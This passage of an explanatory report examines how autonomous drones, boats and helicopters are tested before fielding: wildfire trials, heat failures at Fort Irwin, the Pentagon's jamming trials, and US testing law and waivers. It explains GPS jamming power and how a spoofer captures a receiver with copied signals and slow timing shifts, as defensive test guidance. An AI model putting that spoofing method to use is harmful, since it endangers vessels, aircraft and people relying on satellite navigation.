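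Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Autonomous Black Hawk helicopter tested by Sikorsky and Rain for wildfire control* reports that the helicopter made three drops on a propane ring about 30 centimetres across, with flames 8 to 15 centimetres high, in a crosswind of 8 to 10 knots. Sikorsky said the demonstration illustrated the potential of autonomous aircraft in conditions such as smoke and turbulence. A propane ring of that size produces very little smoke or turbulence, so the demonstration was evidence of how well the helicopter could find and hit a target in a light wind.

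The next trial, in late April 2025, was harder. The helicopter flew in Southern California at an altitude of 3,300 feet (about 1,000 metres), against brush piles that county firefighters had built and lit. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported gusts of up to 30 knots (15 metres per second). The trade publication AIN (2025) called the gusts occasional and added that a grant from the power company PG&E had helped pay for the tests.

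Burning brush makes real smoke and the wind was strong at times, so these flights are stronger evidence than the propane ring test. They are still weak evidence for a large wildfire, where smoke can cover a whole valley and rising hot air can throw an aircraft about. To judge how well the result applies to such a fire, a fire service would need to know how thick the smoke was along the flight path and how strongly the air moved up and down, as well as the wind speed.

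In June 2026 XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, held two weeks of wildfire finals in Nenana, Alaska. Teams had to detect, locate and suppress fires without human intervention. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* lists speed, accuracy, autonomy and effectiveness as the measures, and describes the field conditions as realistic. "Realistic" is too general for comparing the test conditions with those of a particular wildfire, since it could describe either a calm day or a windy one.

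The competition's target was to put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes, anywhere in an area about the size of San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose combined. Fire protection engineers think even ten minutes may be too slow in some winds, according to the University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss*.

Smaller aircraft have less margin. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) describes a drone called the Thunder Wasp GT that can lift 880 pounds, or about 400 litres of water, and fly for up to 90 minutes. Wind, altitude and payload all affect how long such aircraft can fly. Heat also reduces lift because hot air is thinner. At 3,300 feet on a 43°C day, air is about 19 per cent less dense than in standard conditions at sea level, so a rotor turning at the same speed and angle gives about 19 per cent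 less lift. A drone that can carry its full load on a cool test day may have to carry much less water to a fire on a hot day.

### The case for early use in wildfires

XPRIZE's *Finalist Teams Book* (2026) argues that fire services often detect wildfires and send help too slowly. If a fire's edge spreads at a steady speed in all directions, the fire covers nine times as much ground after 30 minutes as after ten. An aircraft that carries only 400 litres may be able to stop the smaller fire but be almost useless against the larger one.

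Because fires are seasonal, a delay of a few weeks can also set testing back by a year. If a trial planned for September slips until the rains come, testers may have to wait until the next summer for the same conditions, and the aircraft then misses a whole fire season.

Crews can fill part of the gap with prescribed burns, which they light deliberately to clear undergrowth. They choose mild days with light winds to keep the fire under control, so the tests tend to take place in easy conditions even though the fires are real.

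The case for early use is strongest where nothing else is available. Most firefighting aircraft do not fly at night or when smoke hides the terrain, so an autonomous aircraft could help most then. But the published trials offer the least evidence for these conditions. The same is true of the rescue boat in heavy seas.

An aircraft with nobody on board can still kill people by dropping its load on a ground crew or flying into a crewed aircraft. In January 2025 a private drone far smaller than a Black Hawk hit a water bomber over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and put the plane out of service for days. A fire service that fields an autonomous helicopter early needs to count the missions other aircraft would miss while keeping clear of it.

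A fire service has good reason to start using the system early on small, isolated fires in light smoke, if the aviation regulator approves the flights. The trials resemble those fires fairly closely, and some may grow out of control if the service waits. The trials give much less support for early use on a large fire with thick smoke and crewed aircraft nearby.

### Heat at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the US Army took 9,700 soldiers to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for a ten-day exercise called Project Convergence. They fought a simulated war using new drones and a new command network. The temperature had reached 106°F (41°C) shortly beforehand, and the Army wanted to see how well commercial equipment would work in the heat, according to Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). A division in the exercise had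 tested the network in milder weather in Colorado in May.

During the exercise, the temperature approached 43°C. Servers overheated, and batteries drained and would not recharge, according to the news site Minval's account of an October report in The Wall Street Journal. Soldiers flew the drones for no more than half their maximum flight time to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft. Strong winds made some drones hard to control.

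Electronics can shed heat only while they are hotter than the air around them, so they get rid of less of it on a hot day. Suppose the rescue boat's computer sits in a sealed box to keep out spray. It shuts down at 85°C, and after a long run it settles 55 degrees above the air temperature. If it takes an hour to complete 63 per cent of that rise, its temperature after *t* hours is:

*air temperature + 55 × (1 − e^(−t))*

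In 20°C air, the computer would settle at 75°C and never shut down. In 43°C air, it would shut down after just under an hour and a half. Neither a full day of testing the boat in spring nor an hour in a heatwave would reveal the problem. Testers would need a long run in hot weather to find it, whereas a long run alone would probably have revealed the Patriot's timing error.

Batteries can fail to recharge for a similar reason. Many makers of lithium-ion batteries set a charging limit of about 45°C. On a 43°C day, a battery that has just come out of a drone or been lying in the sun is probably above that limit, so the charger may not charge it until it cools.

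Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M drone at an exercise, told DefenseScoop that it overheated if he kept it in the air too long and that he had to keep it moving (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was updating the software, cooling and procedures. Another drone at the exercise, the Perimeter 8, had water cooling and worked by day and night.

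Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles. The soldiers shared the sky with other aircraft and had only short periods in which to fly, so heat alone does not explain this. Before one demonstration, a scout had to have dust wiped from his drone's lens. The flight lasted two minutes, too short to reveal much about overheating.

When terminals for the Starlink satellite network overheated and slowed down, the soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over the antennas to cool them. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Shane Taylor wanted to try such measures before paying "quadruple the cost" for special equipment. Another official estimated that the new command equipment would cost at least 50 per cent less than the old.

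The generals have a point, since a cheap terminal that needs a wet cloth may be better than an expensive one that arrives years later. The cloth works because evaporating water carries away a lot of heat, and half a litre can remove 100 watts for more than three hours. But water evaporates much more slowly in humid air, so a repair that worked in the Mojave Desert might fail on a tropical coast. Soldiers also have to carry the water or stay near someone who does.

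Army leaders defended the exercise as a way to find such faults. Alex Miller, the technology chief for the Army's chief of staff, said it had let the Army check companies' claims about their products, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. Finding the faults in an exercise was better than finding them in a war, but the Army could have found the overheating more cheaply by running each drone and terminal for several hours in a hot chamber under lamps. It could then have used the ten days in the desert to look for problems that appear only when thousands of soldiers use the equipment together.

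The exercise was also poorly suited to finding out why something had failed. The Army kept the makers out of the training area so that soldiers had to manage alone, as they would in combat. A spokesman for Teledyne FLIR, which makes another of the drones, told DefenseScoop that this made it hard to tell operator error from a malfunction, and that the company had had very little time to train the soldiers. In August the Army's test command was still working on its results for the network.

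Pilots also lost contact when their drones flew behind a ridge, because radio signals at the frequencies small drones use barely pass through rock. The scouts had trained on the flat plains of Colorado, where this seldom happened. Some drones could return by themselves after losing the signal. For others, soldiers had to carry the antenna uphill to reconnect, which could reveal their position to the enemy.

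## Testing for jamming and false signals

An enemy with a transmitter can cut off a drone's radio almost anywhere, whereas a ridge that blocks the radio stays in place, so pilots can learn to fly around it. The enemy can jam the radio by drowning the signal in stronger noise, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one. A coast guard with no enemy can still encounter both, because a jammer aimed at someone else's drones also affects nearby boats.

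### The three links

Most drones and autonomous boats depend on three radio links. They use satellite navigation, such as GPS, to work out where they are. They receive orders over a control link, and they send camera pictures back to the operator over a video link.

Satellite navigation is the easiest to jam because the satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away. Their signal reaches a receiver with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. If nothing stands between a jammer and a simple antenna, the jammer's signal arrives with this power:

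*power received = power sent × (wavelength ÷ (4π × distance))²*

At the main civilian GPS signal's wavelength of 0.19 metres, a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, some 23,000 times as much as the satellite. That is a difference of 44 decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. An ordinary receiver can pick out the satellite's signal from noise perhaps a thousand times stronger by matching the signal's known pattern, but not from noise 23,000 times stronger. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can weaken the jammer's signal, so a boat in a sheltered harbour may still receive GPS when it would lose it in open water.

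A jammer's signal competes with the operator's on the drone's control link. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer that transmits at the same power and frequency, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's when it reaches the drone. Drones therefore become harder to control as they approach a defended target, where the operator most needs control.

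The video link runs from the drone to the operator, so a jammer has to overpower it at the operator's receiver, which is usually farther from the enemy. The enemy may prefer to watch the video instead of jamming it. A Ukrainian company, Phantom Defense, told the news site LB.ua that it had intercepted video from drones in flight at a Pentagon trial in 2026. Testers who recorded only whether a drone reached its target would miss this kind of interception.

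Jamming one signal at a time can also hide failures. Many machines return home if they lose the control link, but they may need GPS to find the way. A boat could pass one trial with its control link jammed and another with its GPS jammed, then drift out to sea when it loses both.

### Jamming and spoofing

A jammed receiver usually stops giving positions or gives them with a warning. This alerts the boat's software, which can then slow down, switch to another sensor or ask for help. Engineers still have to write and test that response.

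Spoofing may give a GPS receiver no warning that its position is wrong. The pattern of ordinary civilian GPS signals is public, so a spoofer can transmit copies. A careful spoofer first matches the true signals, then raises the power of the copies until the receiver follows them, and finally shifts their timing little by little so that the receiver reports a false position.

Suppose the rescue boat is holding still beside a wreck while a spoofer makes its reported position drift east by 0.2 metres a second. The boat's autopilot steers west to cancel the drift. After ten minutes the boat is 120 metres from the wreck, but its display shows that it has not moved.

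The software could compare GPS with the boat's motion sensors, but those drift too. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration adds up to 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. The false drift adds up to only 12 metres and 120 metres over the same periods, so the software could not tell it from the sensors' own error. The software could easily catch a sudden jump of a kilometre, but to catch the slow drift, the boat would need a second position fix from something stationary, such as a radar echo from a headland.

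A detector that reacts to every small disagreement interrupts missions with false alarms. A false alarm on one mission in 200 would interrupt five of the boat's 1,000 missions a year, perhaps while somebody is in the water.

Testers also need their own record of the boat's position, because a successful spoofing attack will look like a perfect trial in the boat's log. A surveying instrument on shore would provide that record. The team should then note how far off course the boat went and how long it took to notice, as well as whether it completed the mission.

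### Remedies and their new failure modes

Builders can make a system less dependent on radio, but each of the main methods can fail in ways that an ordinary jamming trial would not reveal.

| Remedy | Interference it helps against | New ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable to the operator | Jamming of the control and video links | The cable snags or breaks, and its drum adds weight |
| Navigation by camera, using stored maps or pictures | Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation | The camera finds nothing to match over water, in the dark, in smoke or on changed ground |
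| Onboard guidance to a chosen target | Loss of the control and video links near the target | The software follows the wrong object, and the operator cannot call it off |

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable uses no radio signal that an enemy could jam or detect. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that troops in Ukraine strongly prefer such drones when they can get them, despite the cost, the risk of tangling and the difficulty of circling back for a second attack. The cable also makes supply harder. At a meeting described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, Pentagon officials acknowledged that a spool cost $100 from one country and $1,000 from another. They required every fibre-optic drone to have a second means of communication, so that a broken cable would not mean losing the drone.

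Of the remedies for jamming, onboard guidance brings remote-controlled machines closest to autonomous ones. Neros, a Californian company, says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, according to Military Times. If the link fails and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, the operator cannot call off the attack. Tests of the guidance therefore need similar objects close together, and some need a target that disappears behind a wall for a few seconds.

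A cable would be impractical for the rescue boat, and a camera would have no landmarks to use offshore. Radar and a compass would help near the coast. Onboard guidance might help most, because once the boat's sensors detect the swimmer, it can reach him without using its own position. It would still need its position to get within detection range.

### The Alaska trial of 2025

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) spent four days near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, testing whether long-range attack drones could find and hit targets while their navigation and communications were being disrupted. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* reprints the account by Defense News, whose reporter watched some of the flights.

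Two American companies took part. AV brought the Red Dragon, which navigates without satellites, and Dragoon brought the Sender, which takes off vertically. On the second day the Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming, then crashed into a hill. On another run the Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end of the four days both drones were getting closer to their targets, but neither performed well under jamming.

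The company had already designed the Red Dragon to navigate without depending on satellites, so its crash is a warning not to assume that a drone can resist jamming because it was designed to. But the crash does not prove that the navigation method failed. Trent Emeneker, who led the project for DIU, said it was too early to tell what had gone wrong because jamming and software bugs can interact in complicated ways. Flying the same route with the jammer off would help to separate them, because a drone that still hit the hill would have a problem other than jamming.

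Two Ukrainian companies also had contracts but stayed in Ukraine, where they were using their drones in the war. One had already met the contract's test requirements, and a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory.

Supporters of fielding sooner could point out that DIU signed four contracts within seven months of inviting proposals, and found serious weaknesses before anyone placed a large order. But Emeneker, asked to imagine a war starting the next day, said the United States did not have what it needed. Although testing two drones over four days was not enough to estimate a failure rate, it showed that buyers should not accept a company's claims about resistance to jamming without checking them.

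### The first Drone Dominance trial

Eight months after the Alaska flights, the Pentagon held a much larger trial without jamming. The trial was the first round of its Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones, and ran from mid-February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia.

About 100 service members flew the drones after two hours of training on each model. They attacked stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away, then looked for targets in an urban area, where buildings block radio signals. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports roughly 800 flights. DroneXL reports 25 entrants, while DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* names 26. The extra entrant is probably Skycutter, a British company that was missing from the original list of 25 and later won.

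Accounts disagree about whether the trial included jamming. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target as Gauntlet II Opens* (2026) attributes Skycutter's victory to "deeply contested electromagnetic environments" in which radio-controlled rivals lost control. This is very probably wrong. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the distance runs as taking place in "a non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the trial explicitly left out resistance to counter-drone defences. The programme's own documents presented such defences as an addition for the second round.

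Skycutter's drone, made with the Ukrainian company SkyFall, is controlled through a fibre-optic cable about 20 kilometres long. The cable gave it an advantage even without jamming, because radio signals weaken with distance and behind trees and walls, while a cable keeps the picture clear. DIU later said that only 24 per cent of drones in this trial reached 10 kilometres, so many were struggling before anyone tried to jam them.

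Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100, followed by Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3. The other eight companies that qualified for orders scored between 70 and 80.3. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the scores combined results on the two kinds of mission with the operators' opinions and each company's estimated capacity to produce drones, so they are not success rates.

The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones from the eleven companies. In June a DIU official said the Pentagon had ordered all 30,000, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Tech Times counted only 20,000 that month, and Roblin counted 22,320 in August, when part shortages were delaying deliveries.

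There was a reasonable case for starting this way, because soldiers can train with drones that cannot resist jamming, and manufacturers needed orders before they would expand. One official told companies that the programme was happy with a "60 percent solution" and would work out the rest later. That is sensible as long as commanders know what is missing. Without that knowledge, a unit that receives a high-scoring drone could be in danger when it fights an enemy with jammers.

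### The second Drone Dominance trial

The second trial was harder from the start. In June, 49 companies brought 79 models to a qualifying round at Camp Grayling, Michigan. Nineteen of them went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, with 23 models. According to LB.ua, the Fort Carson trial ran from 24 August to 2 September.

The Pentagon hired three companies to attack the drones' signals. One was Phantom Defense, which brought several kinds of jammer and equipment for intercepting video. Phantom says it suppressed drones, but the report doesn't give the number of drones or the share of attempts that worked. Phantom also has an interest in saying its jammers work, since it supplies them. It counted 14 drone makers, while DIU counted 19. The gap could mean that five companies never flew against the jammers, but neither account explains it.

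The trial seems to have been less demanding than planned. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes a plan for targets up to 20 kilometres away and "continuous electronic warfare" against control links and satellite navigation. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that the long-range targets were 15 kilometres away and that jamming took place in separate lanes. Crews repeated part of each run after dark.

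The result that DIU publicised most was that all 11 models in the long-range contest had reached 15 kilometres, according to its statement quoted in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). If the jammers were in other lanes, those flights may have taken place without jamming. DIU compared the result with the 24 per cent that reached 10 kilometres in the first trial, but the two figures may measure different things. A model can count as reaching 15 kilometres if one of its drones gets there, even if several others crash on the way.

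| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 26 companies with one model each | 19 companies with 23 models |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Longest distance | 10 km | 15 km |
| Jamming | None | In separate lanes |
| Night flights | Optional, with no effect on ranking | Part of each run |
| Operators' training | Two hours | Four days planned |
| Top score | 99.3 | 80.1 in the long-range contest |
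| Drones the Pentagon planned to order | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

Perennial Autonomy won the long-range contest with 80.1 points, 9.2 more than the runner-up, according to *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO won a Department of War competition* (Amir, 2026). Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies took the next four places. Neros won a separate contest for close combat in buildings and other confined spaces, ahead of ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. Military Times reports orders of 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

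### Why the scores do not measure the effect of jamming

The top score fell from 99.3 to 80.1 between the two trials, but nobody can attribute the difference to jamming. Skycutter dropped from first place to fourth in the long-range contest, so it scored no more than the runner-up's 70.9. If it flew the same fibre-optic drone, jamming of the control link can hardly explain a loss of more than 28 points. More likely causes are the longer distance, the dark and the switch to other parts after the programme banned Chinese motors and batteries from the second trial.

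Perennial's result is misleading in the opposite direction. Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2* identifies its entry as the Bumblebee, the drone that Napatree had flown in the first trial. If Perennial used it in the long-range contest, the drone's score barely changed, from 80.3 to 80.1. Jamming could still have lowered the score substantially if months of improvement and better-trained operators offset the loss, so the similar scores don't show that the drone is immune to jamming.

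The field of competitors had also changed. Nine companies placed in one or both contests of the second trial, and four of them (Swarm, XTEND, Vector and ORQA) had taken part in the first trial without winning an order. This is some evidence that rankings in easy conditions poorly predict rankings in hard ones, but it could also be because the four companies used feedback from the first trial to fix their drones.

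To measure the effect of jamming, testers would have the same crews fly the same drones on the same task, with the jammer on for a random half of the flights. The second trial averaged about 80 flights per model, enough for each to have flown 40 with the jammer on and 40 with it off. That would clearly reveal a fall in the success rate from 80 to 50 per cent, but would often miss a fall from 80 to 70. The Pentagon may have collected similar data in the separate lanes. It has reason not to publish the results, since they could show an enemy which jammers worked.

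### How an opponent makes results expire

If the rescue boat passes a good test in six-metre waves this year, it should pass next year unless somebody changes the boat, because the waves won't adapt to it. But an enemy who loses ships to a drone will look for the frequency it uses, build a jammer for that frequency and move the jammer to where the drone flies.

The clearest example from Ukraine is the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell, which the US Army had tested and used in earlier wars before Ukraine received it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent did six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. Both figures could have been accurate. An official who took two months to act on the first would have been planning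 around a shell that now rarely hit its target.

Small American drones built before 2022 also proved vulnerable to electronic warfare in Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, which does not name the models or give failure rates. Without those details, readers cannot tell how well tests at home had predicted failure, or whether anyone had tested the drones against strong jammers.

An opponent who adapts also makes an overall failure rate harder to calculate. The coast guard can weight its results by the share of missions in calm and heavy seas because it can look up those shares in its logs. But suppose a drone fails on 5 per cent of flights against one type of jammer and 60 per cent against another. Equal numbers of trials against each would give an average of 32.5 per cent. An enemy who discovers which jammer works better will use it every time, and the drone will then fail on 60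 per cent of flights. Buyers of military systems should therefore give more weight to the worst result than to the average, at least for any jammer the enemy could readily obtain.

Trials every six months are slow by this standard. The officer in charge of the programme's testing said that requirements change about every 45 days in response to battlefield feedback, or about four times between trials. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Jeanne Shaheen said that drone makers she had met in Odesa spoke of changing their designs every two weeks. According to DroneXL, the programme's manager replied that Ukrainian companies had taken part and would probably receive orders. Including those companies would bring in their experience, but the manager's reply did not address her point about the schedule.

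Builders can change their drones between trials. One American company developed a prototype in two and a half weeks for a November 2026 round of bomber drone trials, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. But each change weakens the evidence from earlier trials, as any software update does.

If a test result is valid for only six weeks, a system that passes once and goes straight into service will soon have no valid result. People who want to field sooner can also cite this short validity period as an argument against long test programmes.

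The two sides could agree on more if they separated evidence of how well a machine resists jamming from evidence of what it does once jamming succeeds. Results against a particular jammer go out of date quickly, so a long campaign to measure resistance precisely would be a waste. Evidence of how the machine responds to a lost signal should stay useful for longer. A boat that stops safely when it loses all three links will probably do so whichever jammer caused the loss, and a boat that speeds up will remain dangerous. Testers should examine this response thoroughly before fielding, then repeat short trials against new jammers for as long as the system is in use. Each result should carry a date and a description of the jammer, including its power, frequency and distance.

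### Why realistic jamming is hard to arrange at home

A jammer's noise can travel far beyond the boundary of a test range. In free space, a 100-watt transmitter could jam an ordinary GPS receiver more than 400 kilometres away, and an airliner at 10,000 metres is in its line of sight at about that distance. The aircraft's body would partly shield the antenna on its roof, but regulators cannot rely on that when passengers are on board. Ambulances, ships and telephone networks also use satellite signals for position or precise time.

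In the United States, test teams have to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages the airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian use of the radio spectrum. Drone Dominance officials told companies in 2026 that coordinating every test was slow for both government and commercial ranges. They were working on simpler permissions but could not promise any soon. A builder who wants to test against jamming early may have to wait for a place on one of the few ranges that allow it, which is a strong reason to do most testing without interference.

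Besides permission to jam, testers need suitable equipment. In DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's test office calls for more jammers, and more varied ones, against GPS and data links. It also wants ranges to reproduce the crowded spectrum of a modern battlefield, with equipment that testers can quickly reprogram as threats change. A range with one old jammer can show that a drone resists that jammer, but in use the drone may encounter dozens of signals at once.

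For unmanned systems, the test office recommends safe areas with their own allocated spectrum, where several systems can operate together. It also wants mobile instruments that record every signal present during a test, which would help with the question Emeneker could not answer in Alaska. If a drone misses its target and nobody recorded the jamming at that moment, engineers may never know whether the jammer caused the miss.

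Testers can do some of the work indoors, without disturbing anyone outside, by feeding false GPS signals into a receiver through a cable or putting the whole machine in a shielded room. These tests are an inexpensive way to find out whether the software notices a slow drift in position. They will miss failures that occur only when several difficulties combine, so a pass should only qualify the machine for an outdoor trial.

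Outdoors, a weak jammer close by can produce the same noise as a strong one far away. For example, a tenth of a milliwatt at 100 metres is equivalent to one watt at 10 kilometres. Ten kilometres from the weak jammer, its noise is only about twice as strong as the satellite signal, which an ordinary receiver can tolerate. If the authorities agreed, the coast guard could use a weak jammer to test its rescue boat in a quiet bay. The test becomes less realistic as the boat moves, because going from 100 to 50 metres from the weak jammer would quadruple the noise, while moving 50 metres closer to a jammer 10 kilometres away would increase it by 1 per cent. Testers would have to adjust the power as the boat moved, or keep the boat near one spot and accept that they had not tested a full rescue.

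## Who can approve fielding, and which tests the rules require

In the United States, the officials who buy a military system decide whether to field it, not the crews who test it. The Pentagon's test office can usually only advise those officials. How much testing they must wait for depends mostly on the cost of the purchase and the buying route they choose.

### The law on full production

Congress created the test office in 1983. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), it did so in response to scandals such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can remove the Director, but must give both Houses of Congress the reasons for the removal.

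The main rule on testing, section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, bars the Pentagon from taking a major weapon beyond "low-rate initial production", the limited first batches, until operational testing is complete. The Director must approve the test plan in writing. The builder's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do when troops use the weapon in combat. Simulations and paper studies alone do not count as an operational test.

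After the test, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defense secretary and Congress's defense committees must receive this report before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production.

Nothing in section 4171 allows an official to waive the test. Its only waiver lets the Director hire an outside adviser who worked on the weapon, if he finds in writing that the adviser will be impartial. The 2026 defence act kept the condition on full production, according to the later copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*.

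The rule requires officials to complete the test, but it does not require the weapon to pass, so they can order full production even after a damning report. The rule also limits production but not use, so an official could legally send the first batch of an untested weapon to war. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, the Director need only send his report as soon as practicable.

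Congress defines a major programme largely by cost. In 2020 prices, the Pentagon's threshold was $525 million for research or about $3.1 billion for procurement. The Navy's 30 medium vessels will cost about $1.2 billion, and the Drone Dominance Program has a budget of $1.1 billion. Neither would have been a major programme on those figures alone, even though a cheap drone can be as dangerous to bystanders as an expensive one.

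The Director can partly close this gap by designating a smaller programme as major, which gives him the right to approve its test plan and the duty to report on the results. The test office's oversight list is therefore very important for cheap autonomous systems.

### Three faster routes

Officials can also choose a buying route with its own testing rules. The table is based on the instructions the Pentagon issued for these routes in 2019 and 2020, and on the laws behind them.

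| Route | Meant for | Time allowed | Testing, and who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent needs | Equipment that troops need to prevent deaths or the failure of a mission | Usually under two years | A quick operational assessment. The defense secretary or an official he designates can waive testing laws and policies. |
| Middle tier | Prototypes, and proven designs that are nearly ready to build | Five years | A demonstration in an operational environment. The rule for major programmes does not apply unless the Director steps in. |
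| Software | Programs that run on their own, or the software inside a weapon | A first usable version within a year | Frequent, mostly automated tests. The rule for major programmes does not normally apply. |

The urgent route gives officials the most freedom. The law behind it has required testers to report any faults they find to the decision-maker, but has not let those faults automatically block deployment. Under such a rule, an official could send out a boat even after testers reported that it had failed six of 20 trials in heavy seas. That is defensible if the official has read the report and troops are dying because they lack any equipment. A legal note published by govinfo still directs the Pentagon to test items bought this way.

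A Navy office could buy a boat's hull through one route and its steering software through the software route, and each could pass its own tests. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025 ran software from a company other than its builder, and its most dangerous behaviour appeared only when the software and the boat were together under tow. Someone therefore has to be responsible for testing the complete boat.

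In November 2025 Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who had run groups of weapons programmes, Military Times reported. Each executive can move money and people between similar programmes, which should speed up decisions. The executives are also responsible for delivering those programmes quickly, which gives them a reason to prefer shorter tests.

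### Extra rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, also requires senior officials to approve most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, once before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the second approval. They check, among other things, that testers have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and that operators can understand and control it.

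Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous guns that defend a base or ship against sudden attack while an operator supervises them. Many counter-drone weapons could fall under the second exemption. Builders must still test exempt weapons, but no top Pentagon official has to agree that the tests were good enough.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review, in which lawyers check that the weapon complies with the laws of war. The update that President Trump has ordered may change these powers.

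The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In live-fire tests, crews fire real munitions at a system to see how well it survives, or fire the system's own munitions to see how well they work. The manual and the directive are Pentagon policy rather than law, so the secretary can rewrite them without asking Congress. In January 2026 he also gave a new board the power to waive rules of this kind.

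### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Department of Defense has used the name "Department of War" alongside its own since September 2025. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also wrote that officials had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

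He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also listed testing and certification, along with contracts, hiring and security approvals, as areas where "blockers" held up experiments and fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board would have the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

The reasoning behind this is stronger than the slogans suggest, because companies replace their best AI models every few months. War on the Rocks reports that approving a system for use on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If approval took 15 months and the supplier released a new model every four, troops would receive a model that was already three or four versions old. Hegseth argued that small teams should give operators AI, gather their feedback within days and update it faster than an enemy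 could adapt. He also argued that failure speeds up learning.

A rule that makes testers repeat paperwork without producing new evidence wastes time and protects nobody, so a board that removes such rules could save lives. Hegseth said in a speech to industry that the Pentagon now treated barriers of this kind as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The term is fair when a delay leaves soldiers with worse equipment.

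But the claim that slowness is the greater risk cannot be true of every system. The memorandum covers AI agents meant to help with planning and attacks, and also a website that gives three million staff access to chatbots. A bad answer from a chatbot may waste ten minutes of an office worker's time, whereas a bad target recommendation can lead to civilian deaths. Hegseth did not estimate either risk or say what he meant by imperfect alignment. AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

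In the rescue boat example, the case for fielding early depends on sea conditions. In calm seas, early use saves lives under either design. In heavy seas, it loses an average of 0.4 lives in six months over the two designs (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20), which is too close for a general preference for speed to settle the decision.

Hegseth ordered his staff to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. He did not order a count of failures. Managers who receive monthly scores for speed but none for safety will probably focus more on speed, even if nobody tells them to take risks.

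The limits of the board's waiver power are not entirely clear. The board cannot waive section 4171, because that is a statute. The directive on autonomous weapons gives the deputy secretary a separate waiver power, but the memorandum does not mention the directive or exempt it from the board's power. A project manager could therefore argue that the board may waive parts of the directive.

An article in War on the Rocks accepts that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but argues that the Pentagon also needs staff, computers and methods for evaluating AI. The department missed its July deadline for showing the first results from its priority projects. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the demand for rapid deployment and called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not name an office to check for these qualities. If a test is slow because nobody is available to run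 it, waiving it leaves officials without the information it would have provided.

### The cuts to the test office

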